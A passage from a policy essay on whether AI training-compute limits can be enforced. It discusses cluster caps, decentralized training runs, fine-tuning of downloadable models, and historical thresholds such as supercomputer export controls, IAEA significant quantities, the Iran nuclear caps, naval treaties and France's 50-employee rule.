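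A limit on training would not prevent any of this by itself, because people could set an existing model to work on algorithms without starting a forbidden training run. Many of its experiments would be small enough to be legal. Restrictions on human researchers would not cover the model's work either. Barnett therefore counts a model that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone directly.

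## Whether many small holdings can add up to a crossing

A limit on training compute applies to one project at a time, so many owners could each obey it and still hold enough chips between them to exceed it. If they do nothing together, officials simply have more chips to track. If they pool their chips to train one model, they may produce something none of them could have trained alone. They may also take a model that someone else has released and improve it in small steps, without anyone carrying out a large training run.

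### Why proposals also limit clusters

Inspectors can find a cluster of chips much more easily than a training run. Barnett writes that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. A limit on unregistered clusters is meant to stop anyone from carrying out a forbidden run in secret.

Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI agreement would leave unregistered, complete about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, they would need five years to reach the agreement's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier figure of two years assumes that the chips run at peak speed.

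The agreement counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so faster chips would not shorten the wait. An owner could keep only eight chips if each were twice as fast as an H100. But the hardware would still get cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $18,000 a decade later, so many more people could afford the maximum the law allowed.

Combining clusters shortens the wait. Twenty owners with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if they lost no speed by working together.

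Better algorithms weaken the cluster limit further. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which a single cluster of 16 H100s could do in about three weeks. To restore the five-year wait, the enforcer would have to cut the cluster limit to a fifth of an H100, little more than one good gaming card. It would then be registering home computers, and the rule would be a general cap on computing power, restricting anyone who owned a powerful computer, whatever they used it for.

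Barnett accepts that lowering the cluster limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He suggests trying a limit on memory first, since large models need a lot of it. Governments could also ask internet providers to watch for suspicious transfers of data, or give the job to intelligence agencies. These measures would leave small owners alone, but they would require more surveillance of everyone's communications.

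### More chips outside the largest companies

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were running. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022.

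Computing power outside the five companies has grown even as its share of the total has shrunk, so these figures don't necessarily mean that tracking is getting easier. Epoch AI finds that total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total grew eightfold over the seven quarters in which the five companies' share rose, and the amount outside those companies grew about sixfold. Much of that amount belongs to Chinese firms, other cloud companies and AI developers, but Epoch AI cannot fully break down the rest.

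The quantity of untracked chips matters more to an enforcer than their share of the total. Suppose officials tracked 99 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The untracked 1 per cent would equal 200,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if their owners could link them perfectly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the most recent yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, officials would have to cut the untracked share from 1 per cent to 0.15 per cent within two years to keep the untracked quantity constant.

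But scattered chips could be used to cross the line only if they can work together, and most were not built to do so over long distances.

### Training one model across many sites

In ordinary training, each chip works through some of the data, calculates how the model should change, and exchanges the result with the others before continuing. This exchange takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 million bits per second, exchanging a single update to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training the model would need some 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

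Researchers get around this by having the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps, and then the sites average their changes. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers can cut it further by rounding the numbers they send or sending only the largest changes.

Large companies can use these methods to join their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method scored 64.1 per cent on a set of tests, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger run, using ten gigawatts of electricity at a dozen sites across thousands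 of kilometres. An enforcer could handle this kind of pooling fairly easily, because it would know where the sites were and could add up the computing one owner did at all of them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs from community projects, in which separate owners train a model together over the internet. The latter could turn many lawful holdings into a forbidden run. The table estimates the training compute of four community projects, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

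| Model | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a line at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s in total | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 at a time, open to anyone with the hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines over the whole run, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10²² | 3% |

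In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call their project the largest of its kind. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as many tokens. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing, so a large amount of pooled computation does not guarantee a capable model.

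Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together are rated at about the speed of 18 H100s. That is large enough that every participant would have had to register under the MIRI agreement. The project shows that about 20 such clusters can work together efficiently. Clusters just small enough to escape registration would probably work together nearly as well.

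Pluralis-8B is a better test of what ordinary owners can do. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven stages, so that each machine held only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days of training, and the run still reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a data centre with H100s. The engineering is impressive, but the hundreds of volunteers together averaged only about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. That is roughly what 19 H100s would deliver in a data centre, and little more than the MIRI agreement would let one person keep at home.

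### How far pooling could grow

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. The gap to a useful frontier model may be smaller, since Anthropic advanced the state of the art in 2026 with some models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Distributed runs have grown quickly from a tiny start. Epoch AI found that the largest run in 2025 used 600,000 times as much computation as the largest in 2020, growth of about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

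Epoch AI does not expect networks of pooled computers to catch up with the largest AI training runs this decade. It thinks engineers can solve the problem of slow connections, but that persuading enough computer owners to contribute will be harder. To estimate how large a network might become, it looked at two earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated the movements of proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. An AI network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, which pays people to contribute their computers, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could expand between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

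Large networks also waste some of their computation. Going from one site to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a run in one data centre to produce an equally good model.

For an enforcer, whether pooled training runs reach the compute limit matters more than whether they catch up with the frontier. If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's total, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three months and 10²⁶ in under two years. If the enforcer started with a limit of 10²⁶ and lowered it threefold a year to offset better algorithms, pooled runs would reach it in about 16 months. Growth may already be slowing, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computation as Consilience. But even a network the size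 of Folding@home could exceed the MIRI agreement's limit 20 times over.

Epoch AI concludes that distributed projects limit how small a model regulation can reach, at least where enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres. A line set below the computing power that volunteers can pool would be hard to enforce without controls on their own machines. The line therefore gets harder to enforce as it falls, even if pooling never improves.

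### Ball's argument against thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks this kind of difficulty is a reason to abandon compute thresholds. His *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, starts from a dilemma that California's yearly review also faces. A fixed threshold covers more and more small developers, but raising it means missing capable models.

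Distributed training makes this worse by hiding the size of a run. Lawmakers had proposed that data-centre owners check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a very large model. But an owner sees only what happens in its own buildings, so a run spread across several owners' data centres might not look large to any of them. Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to identify the few leading companies, but not as the basis for lasting regulation. He adds that if governments try to control AI development, they may drive much of it out of sight, as they did with drugs.

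Ball thought AI training would probably never resemble Folding@home, and said nobody knew whether one run could span different owners or different kinds of chip. He expected progress anyway because almost everyone stood to gain. Large companies could not get enough electricity in one place, universities had a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers faced export controls. Later projects have removed some of these doubts. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and Douillard reports successful training on a mixture of older and newer Google chips.

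However, his argument is only about enforcing the line. A run of 10²⁶ operations crosses a line set at 10²⁶ wherever the chips are. It might still be hard to decide who had crossed it under the law, because a hundred contributors might together produce a frontier model without any of them meeting California's definition of a frontier developer.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* collects several replies to this kind of worry. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says that every connection along a route adds delay, that even light takes time to travel through a cable, and that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run, however they divide it. Governments could track those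 companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power, and could share that information so that a divided run would still be visible as a whole. Anyone building secretly would need sites and cables that are hard to hide.

These are good replies if the limit is near the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take about 2,000 clusters of 16 H100s, worth roughly $1 billion at 2025 prices. It is hard to imagine 2,000 owners keeping that secret, especially since a forbidden project could not recruit strangers openly, as public projects depend on doing. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only 20 clusters, worth roughly $10 million. A group that small would not need a conspicuous building or a new cable, and most of what Heim and Pilz describe would not reveal it.

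An enforcer could still control the supply of chips at either level by recording each new chip as it leaves one of the few factories that make them. That would do little about chips already sold, and the opportunity may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports estimates that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari warns that chip production may stay concentrated for only about that long. China already has a separate supply in Huawei's Ascend chips, though Epoch AI estimates that a major data centre built with them has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

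### Improving models that anyone can download

Transformer makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at practice tasks, which each machine can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, used this method for INTELLECT-2. It started with QwQ-32B, a public model from Alibaba, and coordinated more than 800 machines to improve it. Epoch AI reports that the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that adjusted the model.

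People who improve a released model benefit from everything its original developer spent on it, and the models available to them are good. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI also found in 2025 that frontier performance reaches models small enough for consumer hardware within a year. According to a page of its findings preserved by Longterm Wiki, the delay is 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card costing under $2,500, though the true delay may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

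Running a model on a gaming card is very different from training it there. Somebody with a large data centre has usually done the expensive part of the training, so the spread of these models shows little about what small owners could create by themselves. However, small owners can build on these models instead of starting from nothing.

A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could use up the MIRI agreement's allowance for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in six months. If five groups did this in turn, each starting from the previous group's model, they would add 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total. To stop them, officials would have to add up the training done by groups that might never have met and might not know how much training the model had already received.

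It is uncertain how dangerous this could become. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o although their pretraining losses were almost identical, so training after pretraining can add a lot of capability. But OpenAI had large data centres for that work, and Erdil told Transformer that researchers do not yet understand reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. No small group has shown it can produce a comparable gain.

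Banning large training runs would limit the supply of better models that people could build on, though they would keep those already public. An enforcer could also forbid developers to release any model that modest further training might make dangerous. That would restrict far fewer people than registering every gaming graphics card, but someone would have to judge before each release what capabilities others might later add.

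## What happened to older lines as technology and wealth grew

The United States has already tried to limit other countries' computing power with a single number. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, and officials kept raising the limit as ordinary machines caught up with it. Three other lines from the past century turned out differently. The quantities of uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors watch for have hardly changed. Five navies agreed to limit their battleships in 1922 and then competed in other kinds of ship. French companies cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin.

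### Supercomputers for export

The export limit applied to a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It was therefore closer to a limit on chips than on total training compute. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, gives its history. The table leaves out some smaller steps, and its figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

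| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

On average, the limit doubled every year for a decade. If officials had left it at 195 MTOPS, they would have had to license ordinary office computers, because a typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

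*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the last increase in the computer export limit. An industry group had asked for the increase, and companies had told officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers on the government's list and found only one that made such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the department's own military computing needs.

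In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The limit announced in January 2002 was 19 times that speed.

An export limit is meant to protect a lead without losing too many sales. Once companies in several countries sell a machine, refusing to export it costs American firms business and barely hinders the buyer, so officials have good reason to raise the limit. But a weapons designer who could do useful work with 10,000 MTOPS in 2001 could still do it in 2004, and might have needed less by then if the software had improved. An enforcer trying to prevent a catastrophe would have had to keep the limit at 10,000 or lower it, which by 2004 would have meant requiring licenses for some ordinary desktops. The American government repeatedly chose to let dangerous computers be exported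 rather than restrict ordinary ones, but an enforcer that feared for its survival might choose to restrict the desktops.

Officials had known for years that they could not enforce the limit below a certain level. A Stanford study, summarised by GAO (1998), found that controlling computers slower than 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly futile. The government's 1996 limit for civilian buyers was also 7,000 MTOPS.

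Buyers could also link slower machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already reached about 70,000 by clustering computers that anyone could buy without a licence, and it judged the whole system ineffective. Experts told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department disagreed and thought clustering had made fast computers impossible to control.

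Enforcement was weak even for single machines. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after the United States had refused to license such sales. It moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. In China, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks by January 2002.

The controls did little harm to the economy. Companies needed no licence to sell to Western Europe or Japan. In 2001 they filed 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved 15. The controls stayed narrow because the government gave up most of the protection they were supposed to provide.

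It also restricted computers, which a bomb-maker could do without. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Faster computers help a country improve its weapons, but the essential ingredient is nuclear material.

### Uranium, plutonium and the Iran limits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the term "significant quantity" for roughly the amount of material that could make one bomb. Its glossary, quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount allows for material lost during manufacture. A copy of the agency's table held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives these values:

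- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235, if it makes up at least 20 per cent of the uranium
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium

A country may own far more than one significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors use that figure to decide how small a theft or diversion they must be able to detect. Japan, for example, stores more than eight tonnes of plutonium on its own territory under inspection, about a thousand significant quantities, and has no nuclear weapons. Nuclear power could therefore become a large industry without anyone having to raise the figures.

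Japan is an example of nuclear latency, meaning that it could build a bomb but has not. A latent country may be breaking no rule. If its government decided to build a bomb, the inspectors' early warning might be the only protection other countries had. A company that owns a million AI chips and uses them lawfully poses the same problem.

Even these quantities are disputed. In an analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, researchers from the Natural Resources Defense Council argue that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, at 1 kg and roughly 3 kg. A skilled designer needs less material than a beginner, but the physics of a chain reaction sets a minimum for every designer.

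Uranium becomes more dangerous as the share of uranium-235 rises. In natural uranium, there are about 139 atoms of other uranium for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment removes most of the others:

| Enrichment | Other uranium atoms per atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 139 |
| 3.67% | 26 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 0.11 |

The number of atoms removed is only a rough guide to the effort of enrichment, but it explains why uranium enriched to 60 per cent is nearly ready for a bomb and uranium at 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, is not.

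In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, so the uranium-235 in the permitted stockpile came to

203 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kg

which is less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to enrich a great deal of natural uranium as well. The negotiators chose the limits so that producing enough material for one weapon would take about a year, a nuclear version of the breakout time for AI chips.

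The two caps could not guarantee that year by themselves. A bomb would still have needed the same amount of material, but Iran could have produced it faster with more or better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agreement therefore also restricted how many centrifuges Iran could run and its research on more advanced types. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with limits on chips and research as well as on training. The restrictions on Iran applied to only one industry. The agreement did not limit the country's wealth, and it lifted many of the sanctions that had held its economy back.

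The limits lasted about four years. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran exceeded both caps in 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons to have enriched to that level. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said Iran would need one or two weeks to produce the material for a bomb. Building the bomb would have taken longer.

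By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to an IAEA estimate in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

which agrees with the agency's warning, reported by Shafaq News, that Iran's uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

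That month, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated two months later (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in 2026. In June 2026 American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). By November, inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites, and the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

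The 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear programme failed because governments abandoned them, not because better technology made them obsolete. Mediators may have proposed the same 3.67 per cent enrichment cap again in November 2026, according to an Al Arabiya report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Later that month, the talks stalled over what to do with the uranium Iran already had (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Negotiators can reuse the cap after 11 years because 3.67 per cent means the same as it did in 2015, whereas a limit of 195 MTOPS would be useless for controlling supercomputers today.

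The failure still hurt Iran's economy. While the agreement held, the restrictions fell mainly on enrichment. After it collapsed, the United States imposed sanctions on oil and banking, which made the whole country poorer, and then bombed it. A narrow line can therefore lead to something like a general cap if the enforcer loses confidence in it, even when the line has not moved.

### Battleships and what navies built instead

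The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an expensive race between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It limited the total weight of these ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The countries scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new battleships for ten years.

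Navies put much of the effort they saved into cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could have. Ten thousand tons soon became the standard size for a new heavy cruiser, as designers fitted as much as they could under the limit, and Japan secretly exceeded it with some of its cruisers. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan signed another treaty in London, which capped their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

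The port town that banned cannon and then had to ban light guns would have faced the same sequence. A rule about one class of weapon spread to its nearest substitutes within eight years, but only to other warships. Neither treaty limited merchant fleets, steelworks or national wealth, and taxpayers saved money.

Those shipyards and steelworks gave Japan a form of breakout capacity. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

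By then the battleship was losing its importance. The treaty also capped each country's total carrier tonnage, at 135,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, but it let countries convert some unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. In the Pacific war, carriers did more than battleships to decide who controlled the sea. The negotiators had put their strictest limits on the most powerful weapon of 1922, which was no longer the most powerful by 1942. A limit on pretraining carries the same risk, as Kaplan warned.

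### French companies with 49 employees

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Companies may cross this line if they accept the duties, as AI developers may under Europe's AI Act. Using tax records from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found many more companies with 49 employees than with 50. About 12 per cent of companies with 49 employees had exactly the same number a year later, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52.

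They estimated the cost of the rules from the whole distribution of company sizes. Without the rules, the number of companies should fall smoothly as size increases. The pile at 49, the gap just above it and the shortage of larger companies together indicate how much managers would pay to avoid the duties. For a manufacturer with at least 50 employees, the estimated cost, measured in average annual wages, was

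0.023 × number of employees − 0.94

The rules cost a company with 50 employees about a fifth of one worker's wages, and a company with 100 about 1.4 workers' wages. They acted like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, which was enough to keep companies at 49 employees when they would otherwise have grown into the fifties.

Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Most of the larger figure comes from unemployment, since French wages did not fall enough to offset the cost of the rules. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, also found that companies avoid the line, but they estimated a much smaller effect. In their model, a company pays about one year's salary when it first reaches 50 employees and almost nothing afterwards, and abolishing the rules would raise output per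 worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent.

Some of the companies may have under-reported their staff instead of staying small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted staff from payroll records instead of using the number each company declared on its tax return. In the payroll counts, companies no longer clustered at 49 employees. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 per cent around the threshold. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and got a similar cost, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger companies. But Askenazy and colleagues urge caution about any estimate that assumes companies obeyed the rules.

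If companies understated their number of employees to stay below the threshold of 50, the threshold restrained growth less than it seemed to and gave workers less protection than the law promised. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared number of employees passed 49, so declaring a false number could be enough to avoid the duty to have one. Companies took little risk in doing so, because the number did not affect their taxes and inspectors had no reason to check it. Payroll records were much harder to falsify. A cloud company's records of chip use could provide a similar check on a compute limit, provided officials compared them with what developers reported.

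A prohibition would give developers a stronger reason to stop just short of the line, since they could not pay to cross it. Working just below a compute limit would be harmless if danger began well above it, but a limit set slightly too high would be a serious problem because the best-funded developers would all be working as close to it as they could.

The French threshold of 50 employees for compulsory works councils has nevertheless lasted since 1946, although a company of 49 people now produces far more than it did then. Greater productivity has not made the threshold obsolete, because it is based on how many people work for a company rather than how much they can do.

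### Why some numbers last

A numerical threshold lasts when technical progress does not change how the number relates to the rule's purpose. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is dangerous because of how atomic nuclei split, and 50 employees might still want a works council. The supercomputer limit was based on what was exceptional in 1992, and within a few years that speed no longer was. The battleship limits depended on which ships mattered most in 1922.

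To last, a rule needs both a number that keeps its meaning and enforcers willing to apply it. The Iran caps had the firmest physical basis of the four lines but collapsed within about four years, while the French threshold has survived for 80. The history of technology is mainly useful for judging whether a number will keep its meaning.

Four well-known cases, not chosen at random, cannot establish how often either one fails. Nobody can rerun the 1990s without export controls to see how much the controls slowed anyone's weapons programme. None of the four had a global enforcer. Japan could leave the naval treaty, the United States could leave the Iran agreement, and American exporters could complain that foreign rivals would take their customers. A singleton would have no rival exporters and no partners who could leave, so it might hold a line that these governments gave up. Nobody could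 stop it from moving or abandoning the line, though.

None of these older rules restricted anything as easy to copy as a trained model. A country that learns how to enrich uranium still has to build the centrifuges. The older cases may therefore make recovering from a failure look easier than it would be with AI.

Training compute resembles both uranium and the old supercomputers. Like uranium, it can be measured exactly, and nobody has yet built a leading AI model without a great deal of it. But no known law of physics fixes the number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous. If efficiency triples every year, the amount needed falls eightfold in less than two years, a change as large as the full range of the dispute over significant quantities. A compute limit could last as well as the one for plutonium only if it were set at the minimum that every method needs, and that minimum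 is unknown.

Cheaper chips create pressure to raise the limit, as they did in the 1990s, but better algorithms give the enforcer a reason to lower it. Nuclear inspectors would face the same problem if a bomb took 25 kg of uranium-235 this year, about 8 kg next year and less than 1 kg two years after that, while enrichment kept getting cheaper. They would soon have to inspect university laboratories as closely as they now inspect enrichment plants.
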